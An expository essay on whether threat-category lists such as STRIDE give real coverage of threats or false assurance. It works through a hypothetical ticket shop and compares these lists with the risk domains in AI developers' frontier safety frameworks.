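# Whether lists of threat categories give coverage or false assurance, from STRIDE to AI risk domains

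## What a threat category list is and what it can cover

Threat modelling is the practice of examining a system's design to work out what could go wrong and what to do about it. It comes from software security, where a weakness is much cheaper to fix in a design than in a product people already use. A threat is a way that somebody could cause harm by attacking or misusing the system, or that the system could cause harm by failing. The threat model is a written account of the system, the threats to it and the response to each. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Adam Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, noted that engineers also say "threat" when they mean the attacker, and he gave up trying to force a single definition on "threat modeling".

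Many reviewers search for threats with a category list, a fixed set of headings that they work through one at a time. The best known is STRIDE, which was created at Microsoft in 1999 and is named after the initials of its six headings. Companies that build the most advanced AI models also use short lists, with headings such as biological weapons and cyberattack, to decide which dangers to test a model for. Checking that a reviewer has finished such a list is much easier than working out what finishing it establishes.

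### The six STRIDE categories

*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's developer magazine, begins with six properties of a secure system. Each STRIDE category is the violation of one of these properties. The examples below follow a chart that Shostack used to teach Microsoft's developers.

| Category | Property it violates | What the attacker does | Example |
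|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system establishes who its users are | Impersonates a person, program or site | Posing as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity: only appropriate people change data, in appropriate ways | Modifies data or code | Altering a message as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: users cannot act and later deny it | Denies having done something | "I didn't send that email" |
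| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: data reaches only its intended readers | Exposes information to someone with no right to see it | Putting a customer list on a website |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system is ready when people need it | Stops or slows the service for its users | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: users reach only what someone has allowed them | Gains powers without permission | An ordinary user becoming an administrator |

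The categories overlap, and one attack often leads to another. For example, someone who poses as the administrator (spoofing) can then shut the system down (denial of service). Hernan and colleagues describe an attacker who deletes a salesperson from a company's list so that the person can no longer register sales. They classify this as tampering, but acknowledge that it could equally be denial of service and advise readers not to worry about the terminology. This is sensible advice for finding threats, because people are more likely to notice a threat that fits two categories.

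### STRIDE-per-element

STRIDE's six categories do not by themselves show a reviewer where to look. At first, Microsoft's teams held a large meeting and went through each part of the design, asking what the spoofing threat was, then the tampering threat, and so on. Microsoft's 2007 blog post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* describes this as too ad hoc to work. The observation that some categories apply only to some kinds of component turned the approach into a method.

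The method starts from a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Outside parties are people and systems beyond the designers' control. Processes are running programs, data stores are files and databases, and data flows are arrows showing how information moves between the other elements. Dotted lines, called trust boundaries, mark where control passes from one party to another. Hernan and colleagues add that in a sound diagram, data always has a source, every store has a reader and a writer, and a process always stands between a person and a store.

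For example, an online shop that sells concert tickets deals with two outside parties, its customers and a payment company. It runs two processes. The web shop takes orders and delivers tickets, and the payment checker receives a notice from the payment company when a customer has paid. One database holds the seats and orders. Customers pay on the payment company's site, so the shop never handles card numbers. The system has six data flows. Customers send orders to the web shop, which sends tickets back. The web shop writes orders to the database and reads seats and payments from it. The payment company sends notices to the checker, which records them in the database.

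STRIDE-per-element assigns a set of threat categories to each kind of element, and reviewers fill in a cell for each pairing of an element with one of its categories.

| Kind of element | In the ticket shop | Letters that apply | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | 2 | S, R | 4 |
| Process | 2 | S, T, R, I, D, E | 12 |
| Data store | 1 | T, I, D | 3 |
| Data flow | 6 | T, I, D | 18 |
| Total | 11 | | 37 |

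The reasoning behind the letters is mostly common sense. An outside party may be a person, who can be impersonated or can deny having done something, but "tampering with the customer" means little. A data store holds data and has no privileges to elevate. A process can suffer all six threats. As an exception, Microsoft also assigns repudiation to a store that holds logs, because an attacker may flood or erase the log to deny an action later. If the orders database doubled as the shop's log, there would be 38 cells.

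A full grid of eleven elements by six letters would have 66 cells, so the chart rules out 29 of them before the reviewers begin. This saves a good deal of work, but some of the exclusions could be wrong. Shostack himself noted that the chart leaves out information disclosure by an outside party, which describes some privacy problems quite well. In the ticket shop, an example would be the payment company passing on what it knows about the customers. He made "no claim of universal applicability" for the chart, which reflected the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

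Three filled cells might look like this:

- Payment company, spoofing. Somebody sends the checker a forged notice of payment and collects tickets for nothing. Response: the company signs its notices, and the checker rejects any without a valid signature.
- Flow of orders from customer to web shop, tampering. A buyer rewrites the price in the order before it arrives. Response: the web shop ignores that price and looks up its own.
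- Web shop, denial of service. A flood of requests takes the site down on the morning tickets go on sale. Response: a limit on how many requests one visitor can make per minute.

Many cells end up with less in them. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a "relatively tiny" diagram and concedes that many or most are not meaningful. If a program serves any caller, for instance, it hardly matters who the caller pretends to be. In *Getting Started With The SDL Threat Modeling Tool*, Shostack (2009) described how Microsoft's software generated the cells from the diagram and reported the empty ones. A user could certify that a threat did not apply or was already dealt with elsewhere. The current version, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool*, still offers STRIDE per element.

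So an entry can be a threat with a response, a pointer to another entry or a reason for not pursuing a threat. The ticket shop's reviewers might write "does not apply, same machine" for information disclosure on the flow from the payment checker to the database. Hernan and colleagues discuss such a flow, which stays on the trusted side of the boundary. They suggest that a theorist would skip it and a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They also ask what happens if the database turns out to be on another machine. The entry would then still be in the list, but the reason it gives would no longer hold.

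### Two senses of coverage

Suppose the reviewers finish with an entry in each of the 37 cells. If they say they have covered the system, they could mean that every cell has an entry (cell coverage) or that they have found every serious threat to the shop (threat coverage).

Cell coverage is easy to check. A program can do it, as Microsoft's did, and so can a manager who knows nothing about tickets. Shostack lists it among the standard ways to validate a threat model, along with checking that the drawing matches the finished code and that each threat has a response. Threat coverage can't be checked this way, because the checker would need a complete list of the serious threats, which is what the review set out to produce. In a talk the same year, Shostack (2008) said that people repeatedly complained about Microsoft's earlier methods because it was hard to tell whether a threat model was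 complete.

People confuse filling in the cells of the chart with finding the threats, often without noticing. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), once the reviewers know the elements of the system, "the list of potential threats is automatically determined" by the mnemonic. Taken literally, this equates the two. But the drawing and the chart determine only which questions the reviewers must ask. The reviewers still have to think of the answers, and one question may have several.

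*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, allows a rough estimate of how many threats belong in each cell. They had teams of students analyse parts of a digital publishing system, in diagrams that averaged 14.3 elements. They then used a published catalogue of attacks to count the threats that applied to each diagram, and found an average of 214. A diagram with their average mix of elements has about 47 cells, which works out at four or five threats per cell. At that rate the ticket shop's 37 cells would hold about 170 threats, but 37 entries would be enough to put one in every cell. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because the same eavesdropping threat recurs on many flows and a reviewer can deal with it once, but a list with one entry per cell would still be far from complete.

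Cell coverage also depends on the diagram. If the ticket shop copies its database to backup tapes every night and the diagram omits the tapes, they have no cells, and no report will show a gap. In Shostack's walk-through of the tool, the tester on an imaginary team explains the diagram at a meeting, and within five minutes the team discovers that an important component is missing. Another difficulty is that STRIDE-per-element examines components one at a time. Hernan and colleagues admit that nobody can yet show that components which each resist spoofing will still resist it when joined into a larger system, and they add that threats often appear only then.

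They recommend the analysis by saying that, once finished, it will not guarantee security but will "certainly help you sleep better at night". Whether the reviewers should feel reassured depends on how many of the threats the filled cells cover.

### Three ways a review can fail

When harm comes from a threat that a review should have dealt with, the failure can have happened at three different points.

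A list has a missing category when a threat fits under none of its headings. Each of the six STRIDE headings covers violations of one security property, so if a system can do serious harm while all six properties hold, no heading will prompt a reviewer to look for that harm.

A missed threat is one that belongs under a heading on the list but that nobody thought of. In the ticket shop, the reviewers reach denial of service for the web shop, write down the flood of requests, and go on to the next cell. On the day of the sale, a few hundred automated buyers put every seat in their baskets and never pay. The site keeps running, but no customer can buy a ticket. This is also denial of service, but the reviewers had listed only the flood of requests in that cell.

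Hernan and colleagues, who were experts demonstrating the method, analyzed a system that collects sales figures from a company's sales force. They went through it flow by flow and recorded that somebody might tamper with the figures on their way in. Although tampering was already on their list, they identified replay only when they turned to a more detailed set of questions under that category, from a book by two Microsoft colleagues. In their example of replay, a salesperson sends the same valid figures twice and wins a trip to Hawaii. The attack was well known, but they remark that even "seasoned security folks" could easily overlook it.

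A misjudged threat is one that the reviewers identified but thought too unlikely or too weak to act on. Suppose the reviewers write down the forged payment notice but leave the signatures for a later version, because an outsider would first have to discover the address to which the payment company sends its notices, and that seems far-fetched. If somebody does find the address, they can forge a notice, even though the threat model lists that threat in the right category with a note explaining why it could wait. Security reviewers are prone to this error because they judge the probability of an attack as they would that of an ordinary breakdown. Hernan and colleagues observe that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of showing itself by accident looks negligible, but an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it.

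All three failures can occur even when all 37 cells are filled, and each needs a different repair. Adding a heading fixes only a missing category. Finding missed threats takes more knowledge or imagination under the existing headings, and correcting misjudged threats takes better evidence about what attackers can and will do. People who argue about whether category lists work are often disagreeing about which of these failures is common.

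### Risk domains in AI

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its most advanced models for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, counted at least twelve companies with such a framework in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. Most frameworks concentrate on a few risk domains, which are the headings in their lists: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, and advanced autonomous behaviour by models (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The commitments are usually conditional. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the developer tightens its security, restricts how people can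 use the model and monitors that use in real time. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that legislation, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, increasingly requires them.

A risk domain is much broader than a STRIDE cell, and a model that answers questions on any subject is harder to diagram than a ticket shop, but coverage is ambiguous in both cases. An outsider can check a developer's report that it has tested a model in every domain on its list. That report doesn't establish that the developer has found every serious way the model could cause harm, because any of the three failures could have caused it to miss some. For both STRIDE and risk domains, the question is whether working through a short fixed list brings reviewers closer to threat coverage or mainly gives them more confidence than a full set of cells can support.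 The same list could do both, helping the engineer who fills it in to find threats while misleading the manager who reads that it is complete.

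## The case for reviewing from a fixed list

### A method for people who are not security experts

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced STRIDE in *The threats to our products*, published in an internal Microsoft journal. They asked every product team at the company to look for six kinds of threat while designing its software. Their readers built Windows, Office and Exchange, and most did not work on security, so the article explained each category, gave examples and described which products it concerned. Elevation of privilege, for instance, could not apply to home versions of Windows such as Windows 98, because they already ran everything with full privileges. Kohnfelder and Garg also wanted each team to justify any threat it left unaddressed. They accepted that some denial-of-service attacks are not worth defending against, for example, but said the team should "identify and rationalize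 all such cases".

Security experts at the time usually published the threats they had found rather than a method for finding them. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack contrasts Kohnfelder and Garg's article with a paper on smart cards that he wrote around the same time with the security expert Bruce Schneier. That paper shared the results of their thinking, so readers could learn what threatened smart cards but got less help with finding the threats to a different product. Shostack credits Kohnfelder and Garg with being the first to structure the search for threats. The two documents clearly had different purposes, though others might rank the article lower than Shostack does, since he has spent much of his career promoting its approach.

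The six categories were not enough by themselves. Shostack remembers a manager telling him on his first day at Microsoft, in June 2006, "This threat modeling thing isn't working. Fix it." *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* describes the process he inherited. It had roughly 17 steps, and the first was to list all of one's assumptions, which nobody can do. The process worked very well with an expert in the room, but without one it sometimes worked and sometimes "went sideways". The Windows division alone had 6,000 engineers, too many for an expert to sit with each team.

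In his 2008 account of threat modelling at Microsoft, Shostack, who ran the programme, assumed that most people doing it had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. This was an informed guess rather than a survey result. He had once met a whole security team who were fluent in the jargon but had never taken a class. He compared telling such people to "think like an attacker" to telling security experts to think like a professional chef. The advice achieved little because many had no idea how to follow it and did not like to admit it.

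Involving the engineers would have made sense even if Microsoft had had enough experts, because people who take part in the analysis come to understand the security of what they are building and feel responsible for it. Microsoft had everyone on a development team take part because they knew their own feature better than anyone else did. Microsoft also praised STRIDE-per-element on its blog for producing competent threat models "with relatively little training".

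This led to STRIDE-per-element. Early reviews relied on brainstorming, which Shostack thought might suit experts, though even they struggled to be complete and to get the same results twice. Everyone else needed more specific instructions. The method drew on an analysis by two colleagues, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, of vulnerabilities from a public catalogue and from Microsoft's own security response centre, so the ticket shop's 37 cells reflect where software has tended to fail. Microsoft never published the analysis, so outsiders cannot check how closely the chart fits the record.

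The fixed list was meant to let an engineer with "a modicum of security expertise" be reasonably confident of having found the important threats. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, reported that brainstorming "works a lot better with some structure". This was his judgement after watching many teams, and he gave no figures. When a reviewer of his 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he replied that he claimed only that they were useful.

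### The exhaustiveness argument

Some defenders go further and hold that the six categories leave nothing out. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system is secure when it has all six of the properties behind STRIDE, such as authentication and integrity.
2. Each STRIDE category is the violation of one of these properties.
3. A breach is an event that makes a secure system insecure, so at least one property has failed.
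4. Therefore every breach belongs to at least one STRIDE category.

If S stands for "the system is secure" and P₁ to P₆ for the six properties, then S = P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ P₆. Therefore ¬S = ¬P₁ ∨ ¬P₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬P₆, so a system that is not secure lacks at least one of the properties. Hernan and colleagues supply the first two steps and write that a team that deals with all the threats to each component "can argue that the system is secure". Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concludes that every threat fits under one of the six headings.

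The logic is valid, so anyone who already knows of a breach can find a letter for it. When automated buyers fill their baskets with every seat in a ticket shop, availability fails, so the letter is D. But a reviewer has to start from D and think of the automated buyers, and the argument doesn't help with that. Similarly, every English surname begins with one of 26 letters, and going through the alphabet may well help somebody remember a forgotten name, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

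The guarantee is also weaker for the STRIDE-per-element chart than for the six categories, because the chart leaves out some pairings of element and category. For example, a leak by the payment company counts as information disclosure, but the chart has no cell for it. The fact that the six properties define security therefore doesn't show that the 37 cells cover every threat.

Even with a complete table, the analysis can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, since secure parts can make an insecure whole. Hernan and colleagues can conclude that if any one component is open to spoofing, the system does not properly authenticate all its users.

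The first step, that security consists of these six properties and nothing else, is the most open to dispute. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as a possible event with an undesirable effect "on the system resources", such as files or data on a network. This leaves out harm that a working system does to somebody else. Their article also has a section, after the six categories, on threats that software alone cannot fully address. These include hardware theft, rogue administrators, and "trust abuse", in which a program from a reputable company sends the user's details back to the company without asking. They thought Microsoft could do very little against rogue administrators. They asked product teams to consider all these threats and to explain any that they did not address.

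A defender could reply that the rogue administrator does violate one of the six properties. If the ticket shop's administrator deletes all the orders out of spite, he has changed data inappropriately, which is a failure of integrity. This reply works, but only because "inappropriate" can cover anything harmful. A reviewer would have to recognise the deletion as a threat before seeing that it belonged under tampering, so broadening the definitions to include more harms makes them less useful for finding threats.

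With AI models the problem is worse. Suppose a customer with a valid account asks a model how to make a nerve agent and receives a quick, accurate and private answer. All six security properties behind STRIDE hold. STRIDE was not designed for this case, and AI developers' risk domains do cover it, but there is no comparable argument that those domains are exhaustive. Anyone making one would have to define a safe model as one that is harmless in every listed domain, and a model could meet that definition and still do serious harm in some other way.

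### Prompts rather than categories

Critics have complained that STRIDE's categories overlap and that some threats fit none of them well. Shostack answers that the list is meant to help people think of threats, not to sort them afterwards. This is his main defence of STRIDE, and it does not require the list to be exhaustive. In the *STRIDE* chapter of his book *Threat Modeling*, on O'Reilly's platform, he describes using it as "more like an elicitation technique". He explains that if threats exist in the reviewers' minds rather than in the software or the diagram, the task is to draw them out rather than find them.

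Shostack is more explicit about his newer list, which covers software that calls a large language model. Its eight items include prompt injection (planting instructions for the model in its input), hallucination and over-reliance on the model. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) writes that the items are "intended to be used as prompts, rather than categories", and warns that a reviewer may find a threat and then struggle to decide which category it belongs in.

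Unlike some other defenders of fixed lists, Larry Osterman, who wrote Microsoft's 2007 posts on the method, valued sorting threats into categories. Each category has its own standard defences, so a team that has classified a threat should know how to respond to it. He conceded in *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, on Microsoft's blog, that STRIDE is "not a rigorous classification mechanism", but still found it extremely useful. A few days later he wrote that Microsoft's early STRIDE meetings had been "missing the point", which he said was to identify threats and put them in the right bucket.

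The way specialists have classified replay, in which an attacker sends a valid message a second time, suggests that Shostack has the better account of what the list does well. Kohnfelder and Garg listed replay under spoofing, with a repeated bank debit as their example, whereas Hernan and colleagues later treated it as tampering. This disagreement would be a defect in a classification scheme, but it hardly matters to a reviewer looking for threats, as long as either heading brings replay to mind.

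Reviewers working through one heading can also find threats that belong under another. While examining the data flow that identifies salespeople to their example system, Hernan and colleagues noticed that nobody had specified how salespeople would prove their identity. This is a spoofing threat, which the chart does not assign to data flows, but they were happy to record it there and come across it again later.

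Prompts might help partly because people forget things they know. Hernan and colleagues warn that a reviewer who stops at the obvious threats is limited by "what you happen to remember at the time". In *Magical Approaches to Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack admits that he misses threats when he works without a structure, because he favours attacks he has seen recently or finds fun. He has an interest in saying so, since he earns his living partly by teaching structured methods, but he is also an expert admitting a weakness.

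The same post responds to a speaker who complained that STRIDE produces far too many threats. Shostack sees only three ways to get a short list of the threats that matter: magic, experts so good that they never consider a wrong one, or making a list that is too long and pruning it. He prefers the last. Reviewers can spot and delete a pointless entry, but reading the list won't show them a threat that nobody wrote down.

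Others have objected that no method can anticipate every attack. When *Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Schneier, 2008) linked to Shostack's paper, one reader commented that attacks sometimes happen "in the most unimaginable manner", and another brought up black swans, meaning events that nobody foresees. Shostack replied that it was fine to look for black swans after finding the white ones and taking stock of "the chipmunks, skunks, and deer". He added that almost any application has boring flaws that need fixing, such as failing to check its input. This is good advice about where to begin if ordinary flaws do most of the damage, but it is less reassuring if one unforeseen failure could do more harm than all the ordinary ones together. AI developers wrote their frameworks with harm on that scale in mind.

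If the list is defended as a set of prompts, it can have overlaps and gaps without being any less useful. But because it can have gaps, a team can't present its answers as evidence that it has found everything. Shostack seems to accept this. In his *PHANTOM-B* paper, he acknowledges that STRIDE may not cover the threats peculiar to language models, and he recommends using the new list for the part of the system that contains the model and STRIDE for the whole system. He doesn't try to cover threats to the companies that train models.

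In *Why PHANTOM-B*, Shostack argues for keeping lists of threat categories short because engineers working on AI products already have too much information about threats. The large catalogues are meant to be thorough, but a team with a deadline can't get through them. He says a team can apply his eight prompts in under an hour. He also distinguishes the prompts from lists of common vulnerabilities, which describe what goes wrong with language models in general, whereas his prompts are meant to make a team ask what could go wrong in its own system.

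### Lists as commitments

A list can also help people who took no part in the review. Kohnfelder and Garg told teams to justify the threats they chose not to address, which gave managers something to read and challenge. By 2008, according to Shostack, Microsoft required individuals to sign off that a threat model included all the trust boundaries and accurately described what the team was building. Someone could check both claims against the software, and nobody had to certify that the team had found every threat.

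The argument for using risk domains in AI governance is similar. If a developer promises only to consider all risks before releasing a model, it could claim to have kept that promise whether it spent six months searching or held one meeting. If the model later did serious harm, it would be hard to show in either case that the developer had broken its promise.

Suppose an AI developer names biological weapons as a risk domain. It can measure, for example, how many steps of a harmless laboratory task novices complete with the model's help, compared with novices who have only a search engine. It can set a threshold, say a ratio of two, and promise to restrict access to any model that reaches it. If one model scores 1.2 and its successor 1.8, the developer and its critics can both see that the ratio is approaching the threshold. An auditor with access to the records can check whether the trial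 took place, what the ratio was and whether the developer restricted access as promised.

The numbers here are invented, but the commitments described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have the same conditional form. Legislation makes the point more pressing because a regulator needs something definite to inspect. Outsiders can also dispute a published list, particularly if the developer explains how it chose the headings, as OpenAI does. Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models, because two developers that both list cyberattack may be testing very different skills.

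This is probably the best argument for lists in AI, partly because it does not require the list to be complete. It supports having a list but does not justify stopping the search at the end of it.

### Whether experts do as well without a list

Good security specialists might not need a mnemonic. Some of Shostack's recollections support this, since threat modelling at Microsoft went well whenever the experts were present. Shostack now thinks they drew on a range of techniques and adapted them to the technology they were reviewing. One commenter on Schneier's post, who had been through a review or two at Microsoft, remembered "very knowledgeable people" spending an hour thinking of ways into the system, and a lot of forms to fill in.

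But STRIDE was already part of Microsoft's practice, so the success of these experts does not show how they would have done without it. Hernan and his colleagues were also experts, and they needed extra questions to think of replay, though they might have thought of it later anyway. Anecdotes like these can't settle whether STRIDE helps, and for a long time there was little other evidence. Scandariato and colleagues reported that nobody before them had measured how much effort STRIDE takes or how well it works. Their own study described 57 students using the method and did not compare them with people who worked without it.

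A randomised experiment could settle the question. Researchers would recruit experienced security reviewers and ordinary developers, give them all the same designs and the same amount of time, and randomly assign half of each group to use the list. Judges who did not know who had used the list would then measure each reviewer's precision (the share of reported threats that are real) and recall (the share of real threats that the reviewer reported).

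Recall depends on what the researchers count as the full set of real threats. If they drew up that set with STRIDE, they would favour the reviewers who used STRIDE. A fairer set would combine every valid threat that anyone in the experiment found with flaws discovered later in the real systems. The judges should also count threats outside the six STRIDE categories separately, because a list could help people find threats under its own headings while distracting them from others.

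If the experts found as many serious threats without the list as with it, the objection would be correct about experts. If the same were true of the developers, there would be little reason to teach STRIDE as a way of finding threats. The list might also help developers but make experts less likely to notice threats outside it. In that case it would make sense to give developers the list at the start and let experts write down their own ideas before they see it.

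Even if unaided experts clearly outperformed reviewers using a list, that alone would not justify a software company abandoning its list. Shostack argues that a method should be compared with what people do now, taking into account the effort of changing, rather than with what they would do without constraints. In a division of 6,000 engineers, the usual alternative to an engineer with a list is an engineer without one. By contrast, the companies that build the most advanced AI models are few and can afford to hire virologists and security specialists to examine each model. For them, the shortage of experts is a weaker reason to use a fixed list, and the case depends more on whether the list lets outsiders hold them to their promises.

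## The case that a completed list misleads reviewers

A published list helps outsiders hold a developer to its promises only if they know what a completed list shows. Critics of category lists think that both readers and the reviewers who fill in the list often misjudge this. Most of these critics still use lists of some kind, but they object that reviewers who aim to finish the list can search less well for threats and mislead the people who rely on their work.

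### Stopping when the cells are full

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which fifteen practitioners published in 2020, bases the practice on four questions: what the system is, what can go wrong with it, how to respond, and whether the work was good enough. The STRIDE chart is meant to help answer the second question, but reviewers risk answering an easier one, namely whether every cell has an entry.

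Microsoft's 2012 post on threat modelling tells teams to continue until they have addressed every STRIDE letter for every element of the diagram. *Continuous Threat Modeling* (Tarandach, 2025) also teaches STRIDE, but tells teams to keep going round until nobody can identify another threat. In the ticket shop, Microsoft's rule lets reviewers move on from denial of service once they have dealt with the flood of requests. Tarandach's rule would keep them there until they ran out of ideas, by which time somebody might have thought of the automated buyers who fill their baskets and never pay. Neither rule proves that the search is complete, but people are less likely to mistake running out of ideas for proof.

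Some forms have reviewers fill every category, which is easier than finding every threat. Stellar, a blockchain payments network, asks for at least one issue under each of the six letters in the *STRIDE template* on its developer site. It probably intended this as a minimum, but a busy team can easily treat it as a quota, inventing a repudiation threat to fill a gap and stopping at one spoofing threat when there are five. The template does include a question about whether the team found more issues afterwards.

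An entry can also contain text but no useful information, and a program that looks for blank cells would accept it. Tarandach's slides give the example of a threat that reads "secrets can leak", with the response "stop secrets from leaking".

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on everyday practice. It draws on interviews with 13 security staff at seven large organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. One interviewee found that teams tended to repeat the worked examples from their training, and thought the trainer might as well have given them a checklist. But most teams used STRIDE loosely rather than following the chart cell by cell. Their sessions usually ended either when no new threats came up or when they had covered every element, so the second, stricter rule may be less common than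 critics fear.

### Harm through the normal purchase page

Spending more time on each heading won't necessarily help reviewers find a threat that has no heading. Suppose the ticket shop sells 4,000 seats at £60 each and lets any account buy ten. A reseller has opened 400 accounts in its company's name, which the shop allows. When the sale opens, the reseller's software logs in to each account and buys ten tickets through the normal purchase page. The reseller then lists all 4,000 on a resale site at £200 each. If they all sell, fans will have paid £560,000 more than the shop charged, and neither the shop nor the band will receive any of the extra money.

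None of the six STRIDE categories obviously applies. The accounts belong to the company that opened them, so there is no spoofing. Nobody has altered an order or a price. The shop has a full log of the purchases, and the reseller has no wish to deny them. No private information has leaked, and the site has stayed up and responded quickly. No account exceeded its privileges, since each was allowed to buy ten tickets and bought ten.

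If the shop allowed ten tickets per buyer rather than per account, the reseller would have to pretend to be 400 different people, which STRIDE would class as spoofing. But a shop is unlikely to write that rule until somebody has thought about resellers. STRIDE is much better at finding ways around a system's existing rules than at revealing which rules are missing.

Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, attributes this weakness to an assumption behind most older methods, that a system is behaving correctly if every permission check passes. Elevation of privilege covers people who do things they have no permission to do, so it is little help with an administrator who uses legitimate powers to steal. Beyer recommends asking what each person could cause, as well as which actions the system would permit. Asking this about the ticket shop's customers leads fairly quickly to resellers. Beyer also criticizes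 existing methods for considering actors one at a time, which matters here because any one of the 400 accounts would be harmless by itself.

Beyer works for a security firm and is promoting TRACE, a rival method that keeps STRIDE as one of its steps. The paper compares TRACE with nine established approaches and gives it the top mark on every graded criterion, but Beyer chose the criteria. Still, the observation about authorised harm doesn't depend on whether TRACE is better.

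Other practitioners have made a separate list for such cases. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, explains in *Automated Threats to Web Applications* that unwanted automation often misuses functions that work properly, rather than exploiting a vulnerability. Buying up scarce goods has its own entry, *OAT-005 Scalping*. According to OWASP's *Category:Automated Threat*, the list concentrates on abuse of functionality, with almost no attention to programming bugs.

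### Whether the resellers count as denial of service

A defender of STRIDE would probably put the resellers under denial of service, which Scandariato and colleagues describe as making a resource unavailable to its intended users. The shop intends its tickets for fans, who can't get any.

This reading is reasonable, but it doesn't handle popular concerts well. If 400 fans had each bought ten tickets for their friends in the same few minutes, everyone else would have been shut out just as completely, and nobody would call that an attack. The two mornings look alike from the web shop's side. They differ in who ought to have the tickets, but the diagram shows only "customers". Hernan and colleagues define availability as a system being ready when needed and performing acceptably, and the shop meets that definition on both mornings.

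OWASP notes that people often misreport heavy misuse of a website as denial of service, even when any loss of service is a side effect and not the aim. This mistake can lead a team to choose the wrong defence, such as adding servers or limiting how many requests each visitor can make. If the cause is a ticket reseller using 400 accounts, extra servers would let the reseller finish sooner, and accounts buying at a human pace would stay within the limit. Named tickets or a ballot would work better, but neither is a usual response to denial of service.

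Even if everybody agrees to classify ticket resellers as denial of service, they have only found a letter for a threat they already knew about. Only reviews written before the sale could show whether the D in STRIDE leads people to think of resellers. Some reviewers might well think of them, for instance by asking how a fan could fail to get a ticket. That would be enough to support Shostack's defence of the letters as prompts, but far from enough to show that STRIDE covers every threat.

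Stretching the categories also makes the claim of coverage impossible to test. If denial of service can include resellers and tampering can include a spiteful administrator, it is hard to think of a harm that would not fit one of STRIDE's six categories. No incident could then count against the list, so a lack of counterexamples would not be evidence that it is complete. For a fair test, the list's defenders would have to write down in advance what each category includes, then count how many of the following year's incidents fell outside all six.

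### What the diagram leaves out

STRIDE-per-element generates questions only about things in the diagram. The ticket shop's reviewers could add the missing backup tapes to the diagram, but some things that matter can't be drawn. A data-flow diagram can show orders travelling from customers to the web shop, but it has no symbol for the shop's aim of getting tickets to fans, or for the fact that a £60 seat sells for £200 elsewhere. An interviewee in Verreydt and colleagues' study complained that threat modelling tools make it hard to include business logic, meaning the rules and purposes that the software serves.

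Diagrams of the software itself are often unreliable too. Interviewees in the same study said the documents they received were almost never up to date. *Threat modeling: from infancy to maturity* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) drew on 20 projects that the security company Toreon carried out for nine customers, and listed overlooked parts of the system among the typical problems. Toreon's experts guard against this by going over the diagram on their own after the group session. In one project they spent 15 of their 45 hours on the diagram and 16 on finding and analysing threats. Few development teams could spare that much time.

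Beyer is more concerned about the people and processes around the software. In the ticket shop, these might include a developer whose stolen laptop can send new code to the web shop, or the employee who approves refunds. Beyer argues that a method that models the software but leaves out how people operate it gives "a false sense of coverage". A team could add the laptop to its diagram, but only if it already suspected that the laptop mattered.

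The causes of a breach can be even more remote. In *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers*, Gumbley (2020) describes the NotPetya attack, where malware derived from a state's hacking tools halted shipping at Maersk and chocolate production at Cadbury. Gumbley doubts that any development team could have imagined that chain of events. Every review method has this limit, with or without a list, but a team with a completed list may more easily forget it.

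The diagram can also narrow reviewers' answers. Scandariato and colleagues found that students wrote more accurate security requirements after using STRIDE, but that some of the requirements referred to a data store when they should have referred to the information in it. For example, a ticket shop with a rule protecting its orders database may have no rule about a customer spreadsheet exported from it. The observation comes from only four teams, and the researchers present it as preliminary.

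### Uneven attention

The chart assigns more cells to some categories than to others. In the ticket shop, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service have nine cells each, spoofing and repudiation have four each, and elevation of privilege has two. This is because each data flow arrow adds one cell each to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and none to the other categories. With P processes, S stores and F flows, tampering has P + S + F cells, while elevation of privilege has P. If the reviewers redrew the shop's six flows as twelve, tampering would go from nine cells to fifteen and elevation would stay at two.

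Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends setting aside at least two hours, the first of which usually goes on understanding the system. If reviewers divide the remaining hour equally among 37 cells, they have just over a minute and a half for each. That puts about 44 minutes into the three largest categories and three minutes into elevation of privilege. Yet an attacker who gains administrator access to the web shop could issue free tickets, read every order and turn the site off. Microsoft advises splitting up a system that can't be reviewed in two hours, which gives each cell more time but doesn't change the proportions.

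Reviewers may not divide their attention like this, since a good chair will hurry through trivial cells. The Manifesto warns against a "tendency to overfocus", in which people lose sight of the big picture, but it means overfocusing on adversaries, assets or techniques, not arrows.

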